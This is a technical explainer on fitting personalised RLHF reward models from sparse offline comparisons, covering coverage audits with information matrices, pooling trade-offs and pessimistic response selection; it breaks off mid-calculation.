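# Learning personalised reward models from fixed preference data when some preferences are rarely observed

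## The problem: many users, few comparisons each, and no new data

A personalised reward model scores a language model's responses as one particular user would. Such models grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for adjusting a trained language model to people's preferences. Standard RLHF fits a single reward model to many people's judgements. A personalised model needs evidence about one person, and usually only a handful of that person's choices were collected in the past, with no chance to ask for more. Some of the things that person cares about may appear in only one of those choices, or in none.

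### From comparisons to a policy

The data consist of pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people judged the output of many language models. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the participant preferred that answer. Most people find a choice like this easier than writing an ideal response, so developers can collect comparisons in large numbers.

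A reward model turns the choices into numbers. It gives each pair of prompt x and response a a score r(x, a), and training adjusts the scores until the responses people preferred tend to come out higher. The scores can then steer a language model in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system shows the user the one with the highest reward. In RLHF training, the developer changes the language model itself so as to maximise

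E[r(x, a)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the language model being trained, π₀ is the model before this training, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is needed because a reward model always has errors, and unconstrained optimisation will favour responses that it wrongly scores highly.

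A policy is any rule that takes a prompt and returns a response, such as a language model or best-of-N sampling with a given reward model. Personalisation changes only the reward, replacing r with one that depends on the user.

### A linear reward for each user

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, use it with a personal reward that is linear, r(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a). The feature map φ describes a response by d numbers and is the same for everybody. The preference vector θ holds one user's weights on those numbers, and the learner does not know it. The probability that the user prefers response a to response b is then

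P(a over b) = σ(θ · z), with z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The vector z is the difference between the two responses' features. When the two rewards are equal, the user is equally likely to choose either response. The user chooses a response whose reward is higher by 1 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 95% of the time. Because these probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them. If both responses score the same on a feature, its entry in z is zero, so the comparison gives no information about that feature's weight.

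In practice, φ is the output of a language model's penultimate layer, and θ takes the place of the final layer, with separate weights for each user. The feature vectors are long, with 768 numbers for the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, according to Liu, Shi and Sun. With φ fixed, estimating θ is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. This assumes that some weighted sum of the features can express what the user likes.

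Suppose responses have just two features, formality and detail. A formal, brief response has features (1, 0), a casual, detailed one (0, 1), and a casual, brief one (0, 0). An invented user, Ana, has preference vector (0.6, 0.8), so she likes both qualities, and detail more. When both responses are brief, she picks a formal one over a casual one with probability σ(0.6), about 65%. When both are casual, she picks a detailed one over a brief one with probability σ(0.8), about 69%. Of her ten recorded comparisons, nine are between a formal and a casual response, with z = (1, 0), and one is between a detailed and a brief response, with z = (0, 1).

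Those ten comparisons are offline data. Each entry records a prompt, two responses and a choice, and the learner cannot add entries or influence which pairs Ana saw. This is normal in RLHF, which often relies on static datasets, and in recommendation, where systems learn from logs of past behaviour.

The learner's aim is a policy that serves Ana well, and the suboptimality gap measures how far it falls short:

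SubOpt(π) = E[θ · φ(x, π⋆(x))] − E[θ · φ(x, π(x))]

The expectation is over prompts, and π⋆ is the policy that would give Ana the highest expected reward. For example, a prompt might have two candidate responses, one formal and brief, the other casual and detailed, with rewards for Ana of 0.6 and 0.8. A learner that has learned her taste for formality but not for detail chooses the first, and the gap on that prompt is 0.2. Errors in θ create a gap only when they change which response the learner chooses. An estimate of (0.3, 0.4) halves both weights, but it still ranks the two candidates correctly, so the gap here is zero.

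Many users provide fewer comparisons than Ana's ten. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites a dataset from the public comparison site LM Arena in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) notes that PRISM participants held 5.7 conversations on average. Coverage is how well a person's data informs the directions that decide which response is best. Ten feature differences span at most ten directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, so one person's coverage is bound to be uneven.

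### One reward for everybody

Pooling all users' comparisons is an easy way to get more data, but it can cancel or override individual preferences. Suppose a second user, Ben, has the preference vector (−0.6, −0.8), the exact opposite of Ana's, and both supply thousands of comparisons on both features, enough to make sampling noise negligible. If they supply equal numbers, formal responses win half the time in the pooled data, as do detailed ones, so the best-fitting weights are (0, 0) and every response gets the same score. If Ben supplies two comparisons for each of Ana's, formal responses win 45% of the time, the pooled weight on formality turns negative, and best-of-N sampling gives Ana the casual response whenever the candidates differ only in formality. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not change these results.

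This can hurt even when opinion is less polarised. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider a question on which 51% of users prefer one response and 49% the other. A system that doesn't know who the user is can always give the majority's choice, which fails the same 49% every time, or mix the two responses, which fails everyone about half the time. Their general point is that, if p is the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers the first response, choosing after learning who the user is succeeds with probability E[max(p, 1 − p)]. This is never less than max(E[p], 1 − E[p]), the success rate of choosing beforehand. For Ana and Ben on formality, the two figures are 65% and 50%.

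A pooled fit also settles disagreements between users by a rule that nobody chose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, given unlimited comparisons and a freely adjustable score for each response, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score. This score is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. In voting theory, the Borda rule has a reputation for favouring compromise candidates over ones that some voters love and others dislike.

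The data also fail to show how strongly users prefer one response to another. Suppose four users in five prefer response a by one unit of reward and the fifth prefers b by five units. Response b has the higher average reward, yet a random user picks a about 59% of the time. If each user gives one comparison, the data can reveal only that 59%, however many users there are. Aiyer and Shao trace the problem to the curve of σ, which flattens large differences, and prove that only repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task can recover the ranking by average reward.

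Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that rewards should be personalised because an average reward optimises for a person who may not exist. This disadvantages people who differ from the majority, especially those who differ on several dimensions at once. Gârbacea would keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone and personalise matters such as tone, length and technical level. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, provide some experimental support for the claim about minorities. They used a dataset with eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority vote in only 33% of cases. The pooled reward model failed for that user, but a separate model trained on the user's own data did not.

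### One reward per user

Fitting a separate model to each user removes the bias but adds noise, because each model can overfit to chance choices. Ana has only one comparison on detail. If she picked the detailed response, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on detail grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. If she picked the brief one, which she does 31% of the time, the estimate is minus infinity. A penalty on large weights keeps the estimate finite, but its sign still depends on one choice. Even on formality, where she has nine comparisons, there is an 18% chance that she picks the casual response in most of them and the fitted weight has the wrong sign.

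Having few comparisons per user hurts flexible models more than simple ones. Barreto and colleagues adapted several kinds of model to 500 simulated users, using ten comparisons from each. Neural networks with three or five hidden layers did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters for so few examples. A linear reward model with 32 weights per user, applied to features learned from other people's comparisons, predicted about 70% of choices correctly.

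Separate models can still work well when each user provides enough data. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, they came second among the methods tested, behind one that shares information across users. Those datasets had between 53,000 and 333,000 samples for five to eight users, and with tens of thousands of comparisons per person there is little need for other users' data.

Between the two extremes lies a trade-off. Other people's comparisons reduce the noise in Ana's estimate and add bias to the extent that those people differ from her. The simplest compromise is a weighted average of a user's own estimate and the population's, with weight

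ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

on the user's own. Here τ² (unrelated to the penalty τ above) is the variance of the true parameter across users and V is the sampling variance of this user's estimate. Where people barely differ, or where the user has given almost no data, ω falls towards zero and the population's value takes over.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tried this on 1,394 PRISM participants, predicting their ratings on a 100-point scale by stretching and shifting a shared reward model's scores. The root-mean-square error was 25.52 points with one setting for everybody, 23.73 with a separate fit for each user, and 23.33 with the weighted average. The individual fits therefore overfit somewhat but still beat the pooled one, which is less surprising when each user has only two parameters to estimate. We can learn little from this test about choosing responses, because stretching and shifting don't change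 the order of the scores. The weighted average picked the preferred response exactly as often as the pooled fit, 68.34% of the time.

A finer compromise is to borrow comparisons only from people who resemble Ana. Liu and colleagues build on this idea, but the trade-off remains in choosing how much resemblance to require. A strict standard leaves few comparisons to borrow, but a standard that is too loose would include Ben's.

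### Whether there is a stable preference to fit

All of this assumes that Ana has a preference vector. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should establish this before they personalise anything. They examined 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges from PRISM, each pair rated by a single participant, and found that the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 pairs. One participant rated the same greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A personal model fitted to such ratings would learn noise as if it were the participant's preference.

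People's comparisons are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of them. Stable preferences could produce this level of agreement. If a person picks a favoured response with probability p each time, independently, two sessions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement corresponds to p = 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even Ana, whose preference vector is fixed by construction, would agree with herself on detail only 57% of the time.

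Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. They worry about answers that reflect no preference, and about answers that depend on the wording of a question or the order of the options. This seems to me the stronger objection, because extra comparisons average out chance but not a habit of reacting to wording, and the learner cannot distinguish the two from ten comparisons without repeats. Gârbacea replies that tastes in style and technical level are fairly stable while others, such as tolerance for risk, shift with the situation, and that this calls for better models of preference. The reply is plausible for Ana's two features, but it also means accepting that personalisation has a limit. Dong and colleagues place that limit at the user's own consistency, so a personal model offers almost no gain where people agree with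 each other about as well as they agree with themselves.

Where there is something to gain, the learner first measures which directions of preference the fixed comparisons cover. It then fits Ana's vector and chooses responses cautiously where the fit is weak, a practice known as pessimism. Next, it uses other users' comparisons to supply what her ten lack and, if the rules allow, collects a few more from Ana. The theoretical guarantees for these steps rest on different assumptions, so they need to be compared carefully. Finally, the learner tests the finished model on choices of Ana's that it did not use for fitting.

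## Measuring what a preference dataset covers

Before fitting a reward model, the learner can check which of a user's preferences the recorded comparisons could reveal. Most of this check needs only the pairs of responses the user saw, not which response they chose. It uses the information matrix, which adds up how far the responses in those pairs differed in each direction.

### Building the information matrix

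A comparison with feature difference z contributes the square matrix zzᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is zᵢzⱼ. The information matrix is the sum of these contributions over one user's comparisons:

M = Σ zzᵀ

Swapping the two responses changes z to −z and leaves zzᵀ as it was, so it doesn't matter which response came first.

Ana's ten comparisons are too few to show much, so suppose that she has made 100 and that responses have a third feature, humour. The responses in each pair differ by one unit in exactly one feature: detail in 60 pairs, formality in 38 and humour in 2. With the features in that order, a comparison on detail has z = (1, 0, 0) and adds 1 to the top-left entry of M. The total is

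M = diag(60, 38, 2)

which is a matrix with these three numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

For any direction v of length 1, the amount of information along v is vᵀMv, which equals the sum of (v · z)² over the comparisons. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the information along its eigenvector. Ana's eigenvectors are the three features, with eigenvalues 60, 38 and 2. The smallest eigenvalue is the least information along any direction, including directions that mix several features.

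We can use the slope of σ to estimate the standard error of each weight from these numbers. A comparison is most informative when the user is close to indifferent, where the slope is about 1/4. After n such comparisons, the variance of an estimated weight is about 4/n, so its standard error is about 2/√n. For Ana, this gives 0.26 on detail, 0.32 on formality and 1.41 on humour. The standard error is somewhat larger when preferences are stronger, rising to 2.26/√n for a weight of 1.

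Suppose that every weight lies between −1 and 1. Errors of 0.26 and 0.32 are then small enough to tell a strong liking from a dislike. An estimate with an error of 1.41 is useless, because treating every value in the range as equally likely, with no data, gives a standard deviation of only 0.58. Even if Ana's weight on humour is 1, there is only a 53% chance that both of her choices favour the funnier response.

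A record of 99 comparisons, with 33 on each feature, would give every estimate a standard error of 0.35. Ana's detail and formality estimates would be slightly less precise, but the standard error of her humour estimate would fall to about a quarter of its original value, and the smallest eigenvalue would rise from 2 to 33. With the original mix of pairs, she would have to make 1,650 comparisons for her humour preference to be estimated as precisely.

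Real pairs usually differ in several features at once, which can make per-feature counts misleading. Suppose that 98 of Ana's comparisons set a formal, detailed response against a casual, brief one. Counting by feature gives 98 comparisons on detail and 98 on formality. The corresponding block of M has 98 in all four entries, and its eigenvalues are 196 and 0. The data can be used to estimate the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so they can't be used to determine whether Ana likes detail, formality or both.

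Liu and colleagues prove a general link between the smallest eigenvalue and the error in the whole preference vector. With high probability,

‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ B / (κ √λ_min(M))

Here θ̂ is the estimate, B grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, and κ is the lowest slope that σ can have. They limit preference and feature vectors to length 1, which keeps reward differences within 2 and makes κ about 0.105. For Ana's 100 comparisons, with a standard penalty on large weights and 95% confidence, the bound is about 22. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the bound is useful for seeing how the error scales with coverage, but not for estimating its size. Their M also includes a penalty term, which would raise Ana's smallest eigenvalue from 2 to 11.5. An audit should leave that term out because it doesn't come from the data.

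Eigenvalues also depend on units. Scoring humour from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies the information about its weight by 100, but also divides the range of plausible weights by 10, so the data determine the weight no more precisely relative to that range. Comparing a standard error with the range of plausible weights in the same units avoids this problem.

With thousands of features, one person's smallest eigenvalue is almost always zero, so the auditor learns more from the whole list of eigenvalues or from the information along a few chosen directions. For example, the auditor can get a direction for humour by adding jokes to a sample of responses and averaging the resulting change in φ.

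### Three shortages with different remedies

A small eigenvalue may just mean that the user has made too few comparisons. More comparisons of the same kind fix this slowly, since halving every standard error takes four times as many. Ana's record on humour could improve this way, but only about one in 50 of her comparisons bears on humour.

More data cannot help if the responses never differ along a dimension. If none of Ana's pairs had differed in humour, the third eigenvalue would be 0, even with a million pairs. Other users' comparisons would not help either if they came from the same source.

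Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found this shortage in the output of 21 language models. They looked at two dimensions that explain much of the variation in values between people worldwide: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. On 60 everyday prompts, only 15% of four-response sets, averaged across models, included a traditional response, and 30% included a survival one. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help. The study's 15,000 human participants, from five countries, were much more varied. When they chose among responses the researchers had picked to represent different values, many fell on each side of both dimensions.

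Zhang and colleagues tested whether training could overcome the problem. They kept PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o label every pair as a user devoted to one value would. Language models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, beat their untuned versions about as often as chance. The researchers then had a single model write four responses that represent diverse values, a technique they call negatively correlated sampling. Win rates after fine-tuning rose to around 70–90%. The prompts and the labelling rule stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the pairs. However, GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the win rates don't show how well the models would please real people.

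Sometimes the pairs vary but too few users care about the difference. Suppose 1,000 users each see plenty of pairs that differ in humour, but only five users have any preference for or against it. Every information matrix would still indicate good coverage. If Ana is one of the five and has few comparisons of her own, only four other people's data can help estimate her preference, and a method that learns its features from all users' choices may drop humour altogether. More comparisons from the same 1,000 people would improve the estimates for those five but wouldn't add anyone else who cares about humour. Recruiting more people in the same way would add about one such person per 200 recruits, so it is usually better to look for them deliberately.

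The information matrix does not show this last shortage, because it leaves out the choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents data using a few active features at a time, many of which a person can interpret. Across the paper's seven datasets, a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the signal. These features make an audit easier to read, but they are unlikely to include a preference held by five users in a thousand.

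### Why real pairs break item regularity

Theoretical work on pooling users often assumes that the pairs vary in every direction. This assumption, called item regularity, requires the average of zzᵀ over the source of the comparisons to have a smallest eigenvalue λₐ above zero. The smallest eigenvalue of M then grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so that number can be used to measure coverage. The full assumption also limits how extreme the feature differences can be and how the data-collection system could choose pairs.

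Ana's mix of pairs satisfies the requirement. Its average is diag(0.6, 0.38, 0.02), so λₐ is 0.02, yet 100 comparisons say almost nothing about humour. The assumption guarantees that the estimate will improve eventually, and λₐ determines how long that takes. When Liu and colleagues adopt item regularity as a special case, their algorithm pools a user's data only if that user has made at least

(16/λ²) · log(8Ud/(λ²δ))

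comparisons. U is the number of users, d the number of features, δ the permitted chance of failure and λ a slightly reduced λₐ, which they put at no more than 1/d. With 76 users, 768 features and δ = 0.05, this comes to roughly 280 million comparisons per person.

The assumption often fails outright because two responses to the same prompt tend to share features. Suppose a dataset contains pairs of wedding toasts that are all funny and pairs of answers to tax questions that are all serious. The features φ of individual responses vary in humour, but the differences z between paired responses do not. Someone who checked the variety of responses, rather than the variety of differences, would miss this.

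Comparisons can also depend on one another because of how developers collect them. In PRISM, the responses in a conversation's first turn came from different models, but all later responses came from the model the participant preferred in that turn, so the first choice limits which pairs appear later. When someone picks one response out of four, the choice gives three feature differences that all involve the chosen response. For reasons like these, Liu and colleagues drop item regularity from their main results and instead use the smallest eigenvalue of the observed data.

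### Covering the responses that matter

A learner does not need data covering every direction if some directions never affect which response is best. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, distinguish data that cover every policy under consideration from data that cover one good policy. They note that a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue guarantees coverage for any policy but ignores the features that policy would produce. With linear rewards, data that cover a single direction, the policy's mean feature vector, can be enough to estimate that policy's overall value.

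With comparisons, the direction v is the policy's mean features minus those of a reference response, since only differences affect choices. Near indifference, the standard error of the policy's estimated advantage over the reference is 2√(vᵀM⁻¹v). Suppose Ana uses the language model for meeting notes, and a good policy's responses differ from the reference by (0.8, 0.6, 0) on average. The standard error is 0.28, and the gap in the humour data doesn't matter because the average difference in humour is zero. If good responses also added one unit of humour, the standard error would be 1.44.

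In an intermediate case, where humour is called for on one prompt in ten, v is (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) and the error is only 0.32. But this is an average, and on the prompts where the choice depends on humour, Ana's data are still no better than a guess. Jiang and Xie similarly warn that covering the mean direction is enough to estimate a policy's overall value accurately, but accurate values for individual cases require broader coverage.

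An auditor cannot check this narrower kind of coverage directly, because the best policy depends on Ana's unknown weights. The auditor can instead collect prompts and candidate responses like those the finished system will handle, and compute the error for the differences between the responses. Covering only good responses is enough only if the learner avoids poorly covered ones, as a pessimistic learner does. Otherwise, a chance error can make a poorly covered response look best. The ICML 2026 version of *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation* (Liu et al.) also describes the problem as poor coverage of the features that the optimal policy would produce.

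### What public datasets contain

Reddit TL;DR, a collection of judgements on summaries of Reddit posts, has 76 annotators. Liu and colleagues report that the least active made 2 annotations, the most active made over 18,000, and 42 made more than 1,000 each. HH, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, has more comparisons but does not link them to annotators. Zhang and colleagues compare HH with PRISM and with their own dataset, Community Alignment, which they built using negatively correlated sampling. The total for Reddit TL;DR below comes from *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025).

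| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Comparisons per annotator | Identities kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 76 | 64,832 | 2 to over 18,000 | Yes |
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | Unknown | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | Median 19 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | Median 67 | Yes |

The total number of comparisons is a poor guide to what a dataset can support. HH has six times as many as PRISM but cannot support any personal models. Reddit TL;DR can support several, but mostly for its busiest annotators. In the training data that *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) describes, the ten busiest annotators supplied 23,299 comparisons, 61% of the total from the top forty. Researchers often drop less active annotators. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) reports experiments on only the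 top five, with 5,373 comparisons each. Results for such busy annotators provide little evidence about those who made only two comparisons.

Those figures also conflict. Five people with 5,373 comparisons each have 26,865 in total, more than the other paper counts for the top ten. The two teams probably split or filtered the data differently, so an auditor should recount using the exact copy the model will use.

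Community Alignment is the most promising of the four datasets for personalisation. Its typical annotator made over three times as many comparisons as PRISM's, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement directly. But the typical annotator's 67 choices among four responses give at most 201 feature differences, so in a space of 4,096 features, at least 3,895 of that person's eigenvalues are zero.

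In a newer dataset, from *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three hired annotators read the conversation histories of 77 users and judged responses on their behalf. For 80 items, they rated whether a personalised response or an ordinary one better suited each relevant attribute of the user, giving 367 ratings. These ratings are opinions about what somebody else would like, so they cannot replace the user's own comparisons. The annotators found only about 20% of a user's attributes relevant to a given prompt, while language models acting as judges marked 40–60% as relevant. An auditor who asks a language model which preferences matter for a prompt may therefore get too long a list.

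### Learning without annotator identities

If the dataset doesn't record who made each comparison, the comparisons can only be combined into one information matrix for the whole population. That matrix may have large eigenvalues in every direction even when we can't learn anything about any one person's preferences, because opposite choices, such as Ana's and Ben's, cancel out.

Identities also help to show how carefully someone chooses. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users two responses from language models of different quality. In their model, user j picks the stronger model's response with probability

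1/2 + ηⱼ(μ − 1/2)

where μ is the rate at which a fully attentive user would pick it and ηⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the user's attentiveness. Only a series of choices by the same person can reveal ηⱼ. Inattention matters for coverage because, near indifference, a comparison carries only η² times the normal information. If Ana were half attentive, her 60 comparisons on detail would be worth 15, though M would still show 60.

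This kind of quality control could remove users with rare preferences. Much of Cai and Li's analysis assumes that μ is known and the same for everybody. Under that assumption, a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style looks careless, and the filter discards that user's comparisons. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account where the assumption fails. But a single user's choices remain ambiguous, because full attention with μ = 0.6 and 20% attention with μ = 1 both lead the user to pick the stronger model 60% of the time.

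A learner can still recover some information about preferences when the annotators are anonymous. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on simulated control tasks such as driving and operating a kitchen robot. For each comparison, the method subtracts the rejected option's features from the preferred option's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. A new user answers some comparisons, and the method gives more weight to the directions that best predict the answers. The researchers trained one version that used annotator identities to learn the features, and another without identities.

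In the driving task, the version with identities predicted 84.9% of new choices and the anonymous version 78.7%. For a humanoid robot, they predicted 88.3% and 77.9%, and for a robot arm reaching for a target, 93.0% and 93.5%. The anonymous version did better on all three tasks than a single reward model for everybody, which scored 70.2%, 76.3% and 54.7%.

Removing user identities reduced the robot's task success much more than its prediction accuracy. In a kitchen with four possible tasks, prediction accuracy fell from 78.4% to 72.2%, while the success rate on the user's preferred task fell from 66% to 5%. Each simulated user cared about only one objective, so people with mixed preferences might be harder to serve. It is also unclear how far results from robot control apply to language models.

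PCA is a particular worry for rarely observed preferences. Apart from subtracting the mean, PCA on these differences is an eigenvalue analysis of the crowd's information matrix, because reversing the sign of z leaves zzᵀ unchanged. A dimension on which pairs seldom differ therefore produces a small component, which an analyst who keeps only the largest ones will discard. Kalra and colleagues have to fix the number of components in advance and name this as a limitation. An anonymous crowd's answers can suggest directions of preference, but finding the weights that a new user such as Ana puts on them still takes comparisons known to be hers.

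### An audit checklist

1. Count each user's comparisons in the copy of the data that the model will use. Report the median and the smallest count, and check that an identifier links each user's choices.
2. Compute M for each user without any penalty term. Convert each eigenvalue λ into a standard error of 2/√λ and flag every direction where the error is larger than a plausible weight.
3. Read some pairs that differ strongly along each flagged direction, if there are any, to find out what it means. Look for features that always change together.
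4. Compute the information along each flagged direction in all users' comparisons combined. If it is close to zero, new pairs must come from a different source or a different prompt.
5. If the combined information is high, estimate how many users' choices depend on that direction. If there are very few, recruit people who are likely to care about it.
6. Gather prompts and candidate responses from the intended use and compute 2√(zᵀM⁻¹z) for pairs of candidates. If M has zero eigenvalues, treat any difference along those directions as unknown.
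7. Use repeated comparisons to check for careless answers, and do not discard a user merely for disagreeing with the majority.

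## Fitting one user and choosing responses cautiously

After the audit, the learner fits weights to Ana's 100 comparisons by ordinary logistic regression, then uses those weights to choose responses. Choosing is harder than fitting, because the response with the highest estimated reward is often one whose reward the learner has overestimated.

### Maximum likelihood with a ridge penalty

Let each feature difference z run from the response Ana rejected to the one she chose. Regularised maximum likelihood picks the θ that minimises

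L(θ) = −Σ log σ(θ · z) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The sum is small when the model gives high probability to the choices Ana actually made. The second term is the penalty on large weights, known as a ridge penalty. The function is convex, so a standard optimiser finds its single minimum, where

Σ (1 − σ(θ · z)) z = λθ

Each comparison on the left pulls θ towards the chosen response, and pulls harder if the model gave that choice a low probability. The ridge penalty on the right pulls θ towards zero.

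Suppose Ana picked the more detailed response in 36 of 60 pairs, the more formal one in 20 of 38, and the funnier one in both of the remaining two. With λ = 0.64, the estimated weights on detail, formality and humour are (0.4, 0.1, 0.9). Her true weights on detail and formality are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first two estimates are too low, but they depend mostly on her choices. The humour estimate depends mostly on λ, and lowering λ to 0.1 would raise it to 2.1 while barely changing the others.

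### The confidence ellipsoid

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how far such an estimate can be from the truth. They cap the length of θ at B instead of adding a ridge penalty to the fit. With probability at least 1 − δ, their estimate satisfies

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ(M/n + ρI)(θ̂ − θ) ≤ f², with f = C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + ρB²)

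Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features, C is an unspecified constant, and γ, called κ in the previous section, is the lowest slope of σ. The term ρI, a small multiple of the identity matrix I, keeps the matrix invertible when some direction has no data.

The proof has three steps. First, near the true θ, the curvature of the average log-loss in any direction is at least γ times the information per comparison in that direction. Second, the slope of the loss at the true θ comes only from the randomness in Ana's choices, and its size relative to the information in each direction is about √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Third, the fitted θ̂ has a loss no higher than that of the true θ, so it can be far from the true θ only if this noise is large relative to the curvature.

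The vectors that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid centred on θ̂, widest where the data are thinnest. Ana's is about 5.5 times as wide along humour as along detail, because √(60/2) ≈ 5.5. For any direction v, the error v · (θ̂ − θ) is at most

f √(vᵀ(M/n + ρI)⁻¹v)

Maximum likelihood converges in the squared distance on the left side of the first inequality, which weights each direction by its share of the data. With ρ = 0, an error of 1 in detail contributes √0.6, or 0.77, to the distance, while an error of 1 in humour contributes only √0.02, or 0.14. A learner can therefore get close to Ana's θ by this measure without learning whether she likes jokes.

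### How the greedy choice fails

A greedy learner treats the estimate θ̂ as the true preference vector and picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues built an example in which this fails however large the dataset is. The example has one prompt, four responses and the true preference vector (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
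| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | θ̂₁ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | θ̂₂ |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature, so the learner estimates θ₂ well. The last is between a₂ and a₃ and is the only evidence about θ₁. The user prefers a₃ by 1 unit of reward but still picks a₂ with probability σ(−1), about 27%. When that happens, θ̂₁ is positive. Then a₁ appears better than a₄, and a₂ better than a₃, so the learner picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 unit of reward.

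The proof multiplies three numbers: a probability above 0.26 for the misleading answer, a probability of at least 0.5 that θ̂₂ is reasonably accurate, and the loss of 1. The expected suboptimality gap is therefore above 0.1. The theorem covers every n above 1, although the step about θ̂₂ assumes n above 500.

The example depends on there being only one a₂–a₃ comparison, however large n gets. If those comparisons made up a fixed share of the data, even 1%, the greedy learner would eventually get θ₁ right. But a fixed dataset doesn't grow, and Ana's record contains a direction with only one or two comparisons.

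### Pessimism and why it works

A pessimistic learner scores each policy by the worst reward that any vector in the ellipsoid would give it:

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ · u − f √(uᵀ(M/n + ρI)⁻¹u), with u = E[φ(x, π(x))] − v

The learner then picks the policy with the highest Ĵ. The reference vector v holds the features of some standard response. Subtracting v changes the penalty but not which policy is truly best. Without it, the learner would penalise every response for features they all share, which comparisons cannot measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

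In the four-response example, the penalty on a₄ shrinks as 1/√n. The penalties on a₁ and a₂ never fall below a fixed level, because only one comparison provides information about θ₁. Response a₃ has no features and so no penalty. As long as the true θ is in the ellipsoid, the pessimistic learner chooses a₃ or a₄ and loses at most 0.1.

The general proof splits the suboptimality gap into three parts, where J is the true expected reward, measured from the same reference:

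J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest Ĵ. The last is at most zero because Ĵ is the worst-case value over a set that contains the true θ. The first bracket is the amount by which Ĵ underestimates the value of the best policy. Both the true θ and the worst-case one lie within f of θ̂, so this amount is at most twice the penalty on π⋆, and the bound does not depend on errors about any other policy.

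The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ))/n), as long as the square root in the penalty on π⋆ stays bounded. That square root is a concentrability coefficient, which measures how badly the data cover the responses a given policy would choose. The proof also works with any comparator policy in place of π⋆. If Ana's ideal policy tells many jokes and the data don't cover it, the learner still has a guarantee relative to the best policy without jokes.

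### Ana's case, and the price of caution

Suppose response A adds 0.5 units of detail to a plain response and response B adds 0.5 units of humour. The estimated rewards are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for A and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for B, so a greedy learner picks B. For the pessimistic learner, take a penalty of √(uᵀM⁻¹u), with an illustrative weight of 1 and no ridge term:

A: 0.20 − 0.5/√60 ≈ 0.135

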